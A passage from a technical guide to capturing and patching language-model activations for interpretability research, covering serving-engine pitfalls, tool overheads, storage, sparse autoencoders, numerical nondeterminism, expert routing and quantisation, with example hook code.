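A forward hook reaches only the input and output of a PyTorch module. The activations inside an MLP are usually the input to its last linear layer, so a hook on that layer can read them. The attention pattern is harder to reach because the library usually computes it inside a single function call.

### What changes in a serving engine

The hook above is enough for a few thousand short prompts. It is less suited to generating long answers, because Transformers runs roughly ten times slower than vLLM by the UK AI Security Institute's estimate. Serving engines such as vLLM get their speed from optimisations that each break an assumption in the ten lines of code above.

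The first problem is the shape of the array. An engine combines whatever requests are waiting into one list of tokens, with no separate dimension for prompts. If the Colosseum prompt arrives with a 300-token prompt and a third request that is generating its next token, the layer's output has 311 rows, and the last row may belong to another request. The hook therefore needs the engine's records of where each request begins. vLLM-Lens reads two of these records, a list of token boundaries and a list of request numbers. It also discards surplus vectors at the end because, according to *vLLM-lens*, the engine often computes a few more tokens than it returns.

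Engines also cut long prompts into chunks and process them in separate passes. One prompt then produces several captures, and each row's position in the full prompt is its position in the chunk plus the total length of the earlier chunks.

With prefix caching, if a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, such as a shared system message, the engine reuses the stored keys and values for that text. Those tokens don't pass through the layers again, so a hook can't record their activations. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), which describes a system that checks activations for signs of misuse, avoids this problem by reading only the prompt's last token, which vLLM always computes. A study that needs activations at every position should turn prefix caching off.

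A layer's output can also differ between libraries. *VERS* (2026), a study of steering, notes that vLLM keeps the hidden state and the residual as two separate tensors, and that only their sum is the full residual stream. The code above takes the first tensor in the layer's output, which is the residual stream in Transformers but would be only part of it in vLLM. That tensor would still have the right shape, and the code would raise no error.

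With tensor parallelism, researchers also have to choose which GPU to read from. Each GPU computes a partial result for a layer, and the GPUs then add their results together, so they all end up with the same residual vector. vLLM-Lens therefore captures it on only one GPU. Values inside a layer remain split across the GPUs. For example, Muse Glimmer's MLPs have an inner width of 19,968, according to *Optime 30B*, the Hugging Face page for a model derived from it. With four GPUs, each holds 4,992 of these values. DMI-Lib, a capture library by Yu and colleagues, saves every GPU's slice with a label so that the slices can be joined later.

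CUDA graphs are the most awkward obstacle. To avoid the delay of launching thousands of small GPU operations from Python, an engine records the whole sequence once and replays it for each new batch. Replay doesn't run any Python, so an ordinary hook stores nothing during it. The easy fix is to run the engine in eager mode, without graphs, but this slows generation. The alternative is to include the capture in the recording. *Language Model Security Modules* does this by inserting an operation that copies the wanted rows into a fixed block of GPU memory. Replay then repeats the copy, using the same memory addresses each time. The system also changes the label under which vLLM stores compiled models, because vLLM might otherwise load an older graph without the capture.

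A short test catches most of these errors. The researcher captures the activations for one prompt in Transformers, then in the engine, first alone and then among a hundred other requests. The three sets of vectors should agree apart from small numerical differences.

### Attention patterns

An engine's fast attention code never stores the attention pattern, so no hook can read it. For a query q and keys k₁ to kₙ of size d, the weight on key c is

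p_c = exp(s_c − L), with s_c = q·k_c / √d and L = log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

FlashAttention, the usual method of computing attention, processes the keys in blocks. It keeps a running maximum and a running sum, adds each block's contribution to the output and discards the block's scores. The softmax normalizer, L, is known only after the last block, when the scores needed to calculate the attention weights have already been discarded.

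For short prompts, the best option is Transformers with its plain "eager" attention, which does build the table. Yu and colleagues captured every attention weight of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, in one pass over a 17-token sentence about John and Mary. In one head of layer 2, each repeated name attended to its first occurrence.

For long texts, saving queries and keys takes much less space than saving the full attention pattern. IBM's vLLM Hook does this, then recomputes the weights for the heads of interest. For 8,192 tokens in one layer of Muse Glimmer, the queries (32 heads of 128 numbers) and keys (2 heads of 128) take 71 MB at 16 bits, compared with 4.3 GB for the full pattern. vLLM's version of Muse Glimmer normalises queries and keys, rotates them by position in the layers with a sliding window, and rescales the queries. A researcher who saves the queries and keys before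 these steps has to repeat the steps before multiplying them.

Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, take a third approach and change the attention code itself. Their version keeps a key whenever its provisional weight, calculated from the running sum, is above a threshold τ. The sum only grows as more keys arrive, so a provisional weight can only fall, and no key whose final weight is above τ is lost. A second step removes the kept keys whose final weights are below τ. Because the weights for one query add up to 1, at most 1/τ keys can remain, or 100 keys for a threshold of 0.01, however long the text is. On Llama-3.1-8B with 16,000-token prompts, exporting weights this way reduced throughput by 5.2%, while recomputing them reduced it by 19.9%. The method suits studies of which keys a head weights most heavily. It would give misleading results for heads that spread their attention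 thinly, because most of the weight could lie below the threshold.

### Choosing a tool

Several tools do this bookkeeping, and two of the oldest have changed recently. TransformerLens used to rewrite every supported model in its own code, so support for new models arrived late and the rewritten model could differ from the original. Larson's *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) describes the version he released in April, which instead wraps the Hugging Face model and gives its parts uniform names. It supports 48 architectures. At release it could not spread a model over several devices or load quantised weights, but Larson hoped to add support for both within three months. The package index depscope lists version 3.1.0 on its *transformer-lens* page.

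The new version can also change the captured activations. By default, earlier versions folded the normalisation factors into neighbouring weights and centred some of the other weights, but version 3.0 leaves the weights as released unless the user turns this processing on. A probe trained on activations from version 2 may therefore fail on activations from version 3, even with the same model and prompt.

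According to its PyPI page, nnsight, the library behind NDIF, works with any PyTorch model. There is also a version for vLLM. The UK AI Security Institute, which makes a competing tool, tested release 0.6.3 and found nnsight's approach hard to debug.

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite of IBM's add-on dated 4 November. The rewrite captures hidden states, queries and keys, and by default it keeps CUDA graphs running.

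| Tool | What it captures | Where the model runs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | inputs and outputs of modules | Transformers | slow generation |
| TransformerLens 3 | named points in 48 architectures | Transformers | one device at release |
| nnsight | any internal value, and gradients | PyTorch, vLLM or NDIF | slow in published tests |
| vLLM-Lens 1.1.0 | residual stream | vLLM, on one or several machines | other points need changes to its source code |
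| vLLM Hook v1 | hidden states, queries and keys | vLLM | no published measure of its overhead |
| DMI-Lib | almost any tensor | Transformers or vLLM | captures but does not modify |

Of the fast tools, DMI-Lib can capture values at the most points in a model. The user adds two lines to the model's code at each point, and the library copies the value within GPU memory while a separate process moves it out. Yu and colleagues have used it with Qwen3 and Llama models, so someone studying Muse Glimmer would first have to define that model's capture points for the library.

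Attribution patching requires a backward pass, which rules out tools built on serving engines. It can be done with PyTorch hooks, TransformerLens, or nnsight on an ordinary PyTorch model.

### How much capture slows the model

The UK AI Security Institute compared its tool vLLM-Lens with three alternatives on a single GPU. Each tool used OPT-30B, an older Facebook model, to generate 1,000 completions for prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. Each also captured every token's residual vector at one layer. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Transformers with hooks, 10.6 times faster than nnsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM with no capture.

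The institute advises caution because it ran every tool with default settings, on the cluster for which it had tuned its own. For tools without automatic batching, it started at 512 prompts per batch and halved the number until the run fitted in memory. Most of nnsight's delay probably came from a problem that a pending update addressed. In a provisional test of that update, nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. The TransformerLens result probably applies to the old design, because version 3.0 came out in the same month that the institute published its test.

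Most of the 8.1-fold gain comes from vLLM's faster inference. Transformers would have been about ten times slower than vLLM even without hooks, so the test mainly shows the benefit of capturing activations inside a fast engine.

Yu and colleagues instead measured how much each tool slows Transformers. They ran 500 requests through three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on an H100, with seven capture points in every layer. The table lists their results beside the others.

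| Tool | Added cost | Compared with | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 0.4–6.8% | Transformers | Yu and colleagues |
| PyTorch hooks | 34.0–59.8% | Transformers | Yu and colleagues |
| nnsight | 54.1–71.2% | Transformers | Yu and colleagues |
| vLLM-Lens | about 20% | vLLM | UK AI Security Institute |
| nnsight | 154% | vLLM | Blum and colleagues |
| TransformerLens | 443% | vLLM | Blum and colleagues |

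The overheads in the second column are relative to different baselines, so they don't rank the tools by speed. A tool that adds 4% to Transformers is still far slower than one that adds 20% to vLLM. The last two rows give the extra time per generated token when steering one layer, so they only roughly indicate how much time capture would add. DMI-Lib also runs inside vLLM, where it added less than 10% to the time per token at up to 16 requests a second.

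Ordinary hooks are slow largely because they copy data to main memory while the GPU waits. The same copying slowed IBM's tool, vLLM Hook, in a test by Yu and colleagues, where version 0 took 152 to 252 milliseconds to produce a first token, compared with 12 to 34 for plain vLLM. Ko and Chen (2026) reported in *vLLM.hook* that a detector of malicious prompts added only 1% to running time. Both results can be right because the detector reads a few selected attention heads, while Yu and colleagues extracted the hidden states of every layer. Version 1 removes a conflict with CUDA graphs that caused part of the delay, so neither figure describes the current tool.

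No tool can copy data faster than the link between the GPU and main memory allows. When Yu and colleagues switched on 325 capture points, including full attention patterns, DMI-Lib's overhead during prompt processing rose to between 575% and 726%, compared with 807% for PyTorch hooks. The practical remedy is to capture less. DMI-Lib can also skip some requests when the link is full, which is acceptable for monitoring but would leave unplanned gaps in a dataset.

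### Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking

To train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, the interpretability company Goodfire captured activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a smaller model, but a model of this size needs billions.

Goodfire first avoided decode, the slowest part of the work, by preparing all the texts in advance and running only prefill. This works because causal masking makes a model produce the same vectors, apart from numerical noise, whether it is writing a text or reading it back. Goodfire could also do without CUDA graphs, since they mainly speed up decode.

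Goodfire then modified SGLang. Each machine had eight GPUs, with every layer split across them. The modified engine captures the residual stream after the GPUs have combined their results and added the MLP's contribution, so every vector is complete. It copies the vectors into a staging buffer, a block of GPU memory reserved in advance, and immediately continues with the next computation. It also queues a small record with the copy's location, the tokens it holds and a signal that shows when the copy is ready.

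A separate thread waits for that signal, then moves the data to main memory. A third thread works out which token each vector came from. It splits the flattened batch back into separate texts, adds the chunk's starting point to each row number to recover the true position, and labels the result with the text's number. It then compresses the vectors and writes them to disk. Some of SGLang's internal fields have different meanings in prefill and decode, so code written for one phase can mislabel tokens in the other.

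The published numbers are consistent with each other. At two bytes for each of the 7,168 numbers in a vector,

3 × 10⁹ tokens × 7,168 × 2 bytes = 43 TB

Goodfire stored about 33 TB, so compression saved 23%. Each machine processed 14,000 tokens a second, so ten machines would need 3 × 10⁹ / 140,000 = 21,400 seconds, or 5.9 hours, which matches the six hours Goodfire reports. Goodfire's only imprecise figure is its claim that a naive run at 100 tokens a second would take "over a year", when it would take 347 days.

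Six hours on 80 GPUs is 480 GPU-hours, or $960 at $2 each, but Kimi barely fits on eight H100s, so Goodfire probably used larger and more expensive cards. Storage may well be harder to arrange. One layer produces about 200 MB a second on each machine, which an ordinary solid-state drive can handle. All 61 layers would produce 12 GB a second on each machine and 2.6 million GB in total. It therefore makes sense to choose the layer before collecting activations, for instance by training a probe at every layer on a few thousand prompts.

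### Storage for a small study

A study of 10,000 prompts on Muse Glimmer is far easier to handle. At 16 bits per value, one layer's vector for a single token takes 13,312 bytes, and all 53 vectors for that token take 706 kB. The total depends mostly on how many token positions the researcher keeps.

| Vectors kept | Prompts of 10 tokens | Prompts of 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 rows, every token | 71 GB | 1.4 TB |
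| All 53 rows, last token | 7.1 GB | 7.1 GB |
| One layer, every token | 1.3 GB | 27 GB |
| One layer, last token | 0.13 GB | 0.13 GB |

Kimi K2.6 would need 26% more storage for the first two rows and 8% more for the others. A linear probe that reads the last token of each prompt needs only the data in the bottom row, which for a thousand prompts is small enough to email. The full grid for short prompts fits on a laptop. Collecting it in batches of 64 takes 157 forward passes, so PyTorch hooks are fast enough, and a serving engine would only add possible sources of error.

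The choice of file format can corrupt saved activations. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers very large numbers at low precision. NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, does not support bfloat16, so the activations must be converted before NumPy can save them. Converting to 32 bits is safe but doubles the size. Converting to the older float16 format keeps the size but turns any value above 65,504 into infinity, which is a particular risk at the first token. PyTorch's own file format stores bfloat16 without conversion.

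Each file also needs the token numbers, the layer, the exact capture point and the version of the model.

Collecting activations to train a sparse autoencoder on Muse Glimmer falls between these two scales. If 50 million tokens are enough, the activations from one layer take up 0.67 TB. Goodfire's rate works out to 1,750 tokens a second per GPU, and Muse Glimmer does a similar amount of arithmetic per token. At that rate, a single H100 would finish in about eight hours, for $16. A group can avoid storing the activations by training the autoencoder while the model runs and discarding each batch afterwards, but it then has to run the model again for every new setting it tries.

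### Ready-made dictionaries

Someone else may already have done the harvest and published the autoencoder. Its directions are often called features, and the whole set a dictionary. In the usual design, the autoencoder turns an activation h into a long list of mostly zero feature values f and then rebuilds the activation from them:

f = σ(W_e h + b_e),  ĥ = W_d f + b_d

where σ sets small or negative values to zero. With a published dictionary, a researcher who wants to know which features respond to "Colosseum" needs one forward pass and one matrix multiplication, and no training.

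Google's open models have the best selection of published autoencoders. *Language Model Security Modules* uses one with 262,144 features for layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B. Its two matrices hold about 1.3 billion numbers, a third as many as the model. Often only a few features are needed. The rules in the paper's system refer to 15, and when the activation function σ acts on each feature separately, the software can calculate only those 15. Some autoencoders keep the largest few features and set the rest to zero, so the software has to calculate every feature first.

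A newer kind of tool describes an activation in words. *VERS* uses two networks for Qwen3-1.7B. One writes an explanation of an activation, and the other turns the explanation back into an activation. The checkpoints are public, but they require layer 20 activations scaled to a length of 1,000. Unscaled vectors, or vectors from another layer, would produce explanations that mean little.

Larger and newer models have far fewer public dictionaries. Goodfire trained an autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, but its write-up does not offer a download. Muse Glimmer appears to have no public dictionary yet. A researcher who needs features for either model will probably have to harvest activations. A few hundred labelled or contrasting prompts can be enough for a probe or a steering vector, so these do not require harvesting.

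A dictionary trained on a related model sometimes works. Developers usually make a chat model by training a base model further, so the two have the same width and the base model's dictionary runs on the chat model without an error. But the further training changes the weights, so the same sentence produces different vectors. Chat prompts also contain template tokens that may not have appeared in the dictionary's training data. The dictionary is likely to work worst for behaviour that the later training introduced, such as refusing a request, because it is unlikely to have learned a direction for it. The same problem applies to using a dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking on Kimi K2.6.

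Researchers can measure how well a borrowed dictionary fits by calculating the share of variation it fails to rebuild,

FVU = Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. They should calculate it on the original model with ordinary text, and then on the chat model with real chat prompts. It is best to leave out the first token, whose huge vector can dominate both sums. If the value rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the dictionary has probably carried over. If it rises to 0.6, more than half of the variation is missing from the features, and the concept under study may be in the missing part. A second test replaces h with ĥ while the model runs and measures how much worse its predictions become, which shows whether the lost part matters to the model. A dictionary that fails can still serve as the starting point for further training on chat activations, which usually takes less data than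 training a new one.

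## Checking that the instrumented model matches the released one

Captured activations come from the network that the researcher ran. It uses the released weights, or a compressed copy of them, but the researcher chose its precision, software and hooks, and each choice can change the numbers it computes. Most of these changes are tiny, but patching studies measure differences between runs, and some of the effects they look for are also small.

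### Why the same weights give different numbers

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Bfloat16 keeps about eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. (256 + 1) + 1 comes to 256, because 257 rounds down both times, while 256 + (1 + 1) comes to 258. GPUs reduce the problem by keeping running totals at 32 bits, but they still round each total when they store it. Muse Glimmer adds up 6,656 products for every value inside an MLP, and the GPU divides that work among many threads, so anything that changes how the work is divided also changes the order of the additions.

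The instrumented model's outputs can differ from the released model's because the two use different kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out operations. GeometricAGI (2026) replaced the normalisation kernel in Qwen3-0.6B with another library's version of the same formula, and both the hidden states and the output probabilities drifted. Input length can also affect the results. In a PyTorch forum post, *Inconsistent Output for Identical Inputs When Using Linear Projection*, a user passed the same ten vectors through one bfloat16 layer, once alone and once followed by 31 others, and got slightly different results for the ten.

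The KV cache is another cause of mismatches. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared generation with the cache against generation that recomputes the whole text for each token, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems in the 16-bit format FP16. Every pair of answers differed somewhere within 128 tokens, even when the model always chose the most likely token. At 32 bits no token changed. A single changed token counts as a difference, so the 100% rate sounds worse than it is. The cached runs were also more accurate in eight of nine conditions, which is odd because there is no obvious reason why rounding errors would help.

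Their patching test matters more for interpretability. Copying the residual stream from the uncached run into the cached one, one layer at a time, recovered a median of less than 1% of the difference, and copying all layers at once made the difference larger on average. The patch didn't change the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, which still carried the difference. Overwriting the residual stream therefore can't remove the mismatch between a run that uses the cache and one that doesn't.

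Higher precision doesn't always bring a model closer to the released one. Fireworks AI, a company that runs open models for customers, compares set-ups with a measure called k3. For a generated token whose probabilities in the two set-ups have the ratio r, the usual formula is

k3 = r − 1 − log r

which is zero when the probabilities agree. The reference code for Qwen3.5-MoE rounds each expert's contribution to bfloat16 before adding it. Fireworks added the contributions at 32 bits and rounded once, which is more exact, yet k3 rose to 0.005 for text and 0.296 for images. Both values fell to zero when Fireworks put the reference blocks back. The best standard of comparison is therefore the developer's reference implementation at the released precision.

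### When reading a value changes it

A hook that only reads can still change the output. Compilers speed up a model by merging neighbouring operations, which keeps intermediate values inside the processor at 32 bits. A hook needs such a value written to the GPU's main memory in the model's 16-bit storage format, so it splits the merged operation and adds a rounding step.

Yu and colleagues placed DMI-Lib's hooks at different points in Qwen3-0.6B, running on vLLM, and compared the output bit for bit with the unhooked model's.

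| Hook point | Output in bfloat16 | Output at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | identical | identical |
| Queries and keys | changed | identical |
| Values, head outputs, attention output | identical | identical |
| MLP input, inner activations and output | identical | identical |
| Final normalisation and logits | identical | identical |
| Attention scores and pattern | out of reach | out of reach |

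Queries and keys are probably the exception because Qwen3 normalises and rotates them before attention, in several small steps that the compiler can merge. Eager attention makes the attention scores accessible but uses a different kernel, so that set-up needs its own comparison with the original.

The test covers one small dense model on one engine. Other engines may merge different steps, and many merge the residual addition with the normalisation that follows it. Residual-stream hooks often sit between those two steps. Ordinary Transformers code run without a compiler is safer because it writes each intermediate result to memory, so a hook that only reads has no merged step to split.

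### Batches and the order of summation

Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, when sampling plays no part. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) examined why. The main cause is the load on the server, because each request is batched with whatever others are waiting, and the batch size varies. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that kernels split their sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition. Thinking Machines also rejected the popular explanation that GPU threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, replying in a passage that Willison quotes that a typical forward pass contains no such additions.

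The lab wrote batch-invariant kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Zhu (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 requests with the same prompt produced 80 different outputs with the default kernels and only one with the new kernels. The new kernels are slower. A thread with the same title on OpenAI's forum cites a task that went from 26 seconds to 42.

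If the batch is the main cause, a small patching study that runs the same prompts in the same batch on the same GPU should get the same bits each time, even with ordinary kernels. Problems arise when the source prompt runs alone and the target runs with 63 others, or when the last batch of a dataset is smaller than the rest. A serving engine makes the batches harder to control because it assembles them itself.

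Both main engines now offer a remedy. LMSYS built a deterministic mode into SGLang, and vLLM has the VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT setting. That setting at first required an H100 or newer NVIDIA card, but vLLM now lists support for NVIDIA cards from the A100 generation onward, AMD's Instinct cards and some Intel hardware.

Independent tests have found problems with vLLM's batch-invariant mode, so it is probably worth checking before relying on it. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested the mode's initial version and found that none of the small models they tried was batch invariant, though they did not test Qwen3-8B, the model in the original claim. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* (2026), the developer monishver11 investigated intermittent failures on NVIDIA's L4 card with the mode turned on. According to a follow-up issue, the mode breaks on cards older than the H100 when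 the engine uses compilation or CUDA graphs. Even when the mode works, it only makes the model's outputs consistent with each other. They can still differ from the reference code's outputs by a small constant amount, because the mode's kernels may add numbers in a different order.

### When a small difference changes the expert

In a dense model, a tiny numerical difference usually has a tiny effect. In a mixture-of-experts model the effect can be larger, because the router keeps only the highest-scoring experts for each token. Suppose it keeps eight, and the eighth-highest score is 9.0625 and the ninth is 9. These are neighbouring numbers in bfloat16, so moving each score by one rounding step can swap the two experts and send the token to a different one.

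Such narrow margins are common. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measured the gap between the last expert selected and the first one rejected in OLMoE-1B-7B (64 experts) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (128 experts). The median gap was between 0.047 and 0.078, and 62–79% of decisions had a gap below 0.1.

*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) measured how often a mixture-of-experts model selects different experts when the same text goes through an inference engine and then a training engine. About 10% of the routers selected different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. A study that captures activations in vLLM and patches them in Transformers also switches programs, so with a mixture-of-experts model it is safer to do both in one program.

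Quantisation causes many more swaps. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips*, 4-bit weights changed the set of experts in 40–57% of combinations of layer and position. The paper measured the effect of these swaps by evaluating each compressed model again with the original model's router scores, which restored the original choice of experts but left the other errors in place. Routing accounted for 7–15% of the changed predictions at 4 bits and 48–66% at 8 bits. At 8 bits the weights are nearly right, so expert swaps make up a larger share of a smaller total.

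Many expert swaps have no visible effect. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compared the standard route through the last mixture-of-experts layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 alternatives, using correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. The route made almost no difference on tokens the model was confident about, but on uncertain tokens the best alternative gave the correct continuation a much higher probability than the standard route did. Prompts on which the model clearly prefers "Rome" are therefore less affected by this noise than prompts on which it is uncertain. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (2026) reports that two runs can also take different routes and later converge again.

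Matching outputs also don't prove that two runs used the same experts. *Router Drift Control* (2026) constructs a case in which two experts return the same vector for a particular input. If they also have equal routing weights, swapping them leaves every probability unchanged. A study of Kimi should therefore record the selected experts as well as the logits. Recording the experts adds only 480 numbers per token (8 experts in each of 60 layers).

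*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) removes this problem by using integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, so the same weights and input always select the same experts. But an integer version of a released model is an altered copy, so a researcher would still have to compare it with the original.

### Do findings carry over to a quantised copy?

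Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether sparse autoencoder features survive quantisation in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, two small open-weight models. Duan rounded the weights in each output channel to b bits with

Ŵ = s · round(W/s), where s = max|W| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

and ran the original and rounded models on the same text, 200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma. One published autoencoder per model, trained on the full-precision version, turned both sets of activations into features. Duan then correlated each feature's values in the two versions across all tokens. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9 and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

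| Bits | Survived, Pythia | Survived, Gemma | Damaged, Gemma | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved, but about 1,340 of its 7,144 active features fell below the survival threshold, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that the features are intact. Features with low peak activation were the least likely to survive. At 6 bits, 5% of the Gemma features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter.

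The 4-bit row probably overstates the damage in a well-made 4-bit file. Duan used the simplest rounding, with one scale for a whole channel, whereas released formats often give every few dozen weights their own scale. The 46% rise in perplexity suggests how crude this method is. The survival threshold is also strict. At 6 bits, nearly half of Gemma's features missed it, but none was damaged. However, the measure can also miss damage because correlation ignores scale, so a feature that shrank by half on every token would still count as surviving perfectly.

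Research on pruning, which removes weights, also suggests that the method matters. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's published autoencoders to pruned Gemma models. In Gemma 3 1B, the share of variation the autoencoder failed to rebuild was 0.011 before pruning. Dropping the smallest half of the weights raised it to 0.077, but removing half with a more careful method called Wanda raised it only to 0.024. These results are relevant to quantisation because Duan found that pruning and quantisation harm mostly the same features. Of the features lost under at least one of the two, 79–86% were lost under both.

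Duan's experiment contains no interventions, so it can't show whether changing a surviving feature has the same effect in both versions. Duan cites an earlier pruning study in which survival did not reliably predict a feature's causal importance. Probes and steering vectors are also directions in activation space, so it is reasonable to expect strong ones to carry over better than weak ones, but this is an inference from the results for features. Patching results depend on every layer after the patch, each with its own rounding errors, so they could change even if the patched vector is almost right.

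Researchers can test all of these on the model they plan to use. They can apply a probe trained on the 16-bit model to the quantised copy, without retraining the probe, and compare its accuracy on the two versions using the same labelled prompts. For a steering vector, they can compare how the two versions behave at several steering strengths. For patching, they can repeat a few dozen patches on both versions and check whether the large effects appear at the same layers and positions.

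### Models released in low precision

For Kimi K2.5 and K3, the unpacked 16-bit copy is the one that needs checking, because the original weights are mostly 4-bit. Unpacking them to 16 bits recovers no lost detail and may add error, because the product of a 4-bit weight and a 16-bit scaling factor can need eleven significant binary digits and bfloat16 keeps only eight.

Some developers release a model in more than one precision. vLLM (2026) describes Tencent's Hy3 as available in both bfloat16 and an 8-bit format. Researchers can study either version, but they should name the one they used and not assume that their findings hold for the other. Meta also released 4-bit files for Muse Glimmer, but these are compressed copies of the 16-bit release.

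### A test procedure, with numbers

The following checks use the Colosseum prompt in Muse Glimmer and measure the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". The results are invented but plausible in size.

Before starting, the researcher should calculate the logits in 32-bit precision, because neighbouring bfloat16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. In bfloat16, if a patch slightly changed a logit of 18 for "Rome", the logit would appear either to stay the same or to jump by 0.125.

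| Check | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Reference code, released weights, no hooks | −5.00 |
| The study's own set-up, no hooks | −4.97 |
| The same batch with reading hooks attached | −4.97 |
| 20 repeats in the batches the study will use | mean −4.97, standard deviation 0.03 |
| Self-patch at each of the 530 cells | largest change 0.10 |

The first two rows differ by 0.03, which is negligible compared with a preference of 5 logits. A gap of 1 would need explaining, and the most likely causes would be a wrong template, a different precision or a faulty kernel. The third row shows that reading the activations changes nothing here. The researcher should also compare the full list of logits, because two errors can cancel out in a single difference.

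A self-patch replaces an activation with its own value from the same prompt:

M(target, with hₗ,ᵢ replaced by hₗ,ᵢ(target)) − M(target) ≈ 0

A self-patch, which writes back the same activations the hook just read, should not change the model's output at all if the batches are identical and the number format stays the same. A large change means that the hook writes something other than what it read. For example, vLLM splits the residual stream into two tensors that are later added together. Code that writes the full stream into one tensor and leaves the other unchanged counts the second tensor twice, and a self-patch reveals this mistake immediately.

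A self-patch can also give a result of zero when the hook writes nothing, or when it reads and writes at the same wrong position. It therefore needs a second test that must produce a change. The alignment test for prompt pairs works well because it should turn the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run.

The last two rows of the table give the noise floor. The standard deviation is 0.03, so a threshold of two standard deviations would be 0.06, but about 24 patches in a grid of 530 would exceed that by chance. The largest self-patch change, 0.10, is a better guide because it comes from the same number of attempts. If the researcher accepts only effects more than three times as large, the threshold is 0.3. A patch that moves the logit difference by 6 is well above this, while one that moves it by 0.08 is indistinguishable from noise. For a patch that moves it by 0.2, the researcher can repeat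 the run 20 times, which reduces the uncertainty of the average to about 0.007.

Averaging over 100 prompt pairs also reduces random noise from 0.03 to 0.003. It doesn't reduce a constant shift from a kernel or a hook, so that shift limits how small an effect a study can detect.

The noise is less regular in Kimi. Fireworks AI compared token probabilities in Kimi K2.5 over 25 prompts, generating 200 tokens for each. With all merged kernels switched off, k3 still averaged 0.000070, which the company treats as its noise floor. Turning on one merged operation in the MLP raised the average to 0.000193. For small differences, k3 is about half the square of the difference in log-probability, so these averages correspond to typical differences of 0.012 and 0.020. They can hide rare, much larger jumps that occur when a token changes experts. A threshold based on the standard deviation would miss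 these jumps, so it is safer to base the threshold on the largest self-patch change. If one patch stands out, the researcher should check whether the selected experts also changed in a self-patch at the same place.

A quantised copy can pass every repeat and self-patch test because it reproduces its own errors exactly. Only comparing it with the released model reveals them. Someone studying Muse Glimmer's 4-bit weights on a 24 GB card can rent an H100 for an hour and rerun the most important patches on the 16-bit release.

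## Running activation patching and estimating its cost

A patching experiment takes three runs of the model. The clean run processes the prompt whose answer the researcher wants to explain, here "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the researcher saves its activations. The corrupted run processes the Colosseum prompt and supplies the baseline. The patched run processes the Colosseum prompt again while a hook overwrites one activation with the saved one from the clean run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* expresses the effect as a share of the whole gap between the first two runs:

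E = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If LD is 6 in the clean run and −5 in the corrupted run, and a patch raises it to 1, then E = 6/11, or about 0.55. An E of 0 means the patch did not change LD, and 1 means it restored LD to its clean value. E is negative for components that work against the right answer.

### What a patched run needs

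To patch an activation, the researcher needs write access at the chosen site, the source activation from the same site, two prompts that line up token by token, and a measure of the output. The model must then recompute everything that depends on the patched value, which means the later layers at that position and, through attention, at every position after it.

In the Transformers library, a hook that returns a value replaces the layer's output, and PyTorch then computes the rest of the network from the new value. The code below patches every position of the twentieth layer in a single pass:

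```python
def patch(module, inputs, output):
    h = (output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output).clone()
    i = torch.arange(h.shape[1], device=h.device)
    h[i, i] = source[i]
    return (h, *output[1:]) if isinstance(output, tuple) else h

handle = layers[19].register_forward_hook(patch)
with torch.no_grad():
    logits = model(copies, use_cache=False).logits[:, -1]
handle.remove()
```

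Here "copies" holds one copy of the Colosseum prompt per token, so a ten-token prompt gives ten rows, and "source" holds the Eiffel Tower vectors from the same layer. The hook patches the first row at the first position, the second row at the second position, and so on. This produces ten sets of final logits, one per patch.

When a model is split by tensor parallelism, capturing the residual vector from one GPU is enough, but a patch has to write the new vector on every GPU. Otherwise the GPUs compute the next layer from different inputs.

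### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

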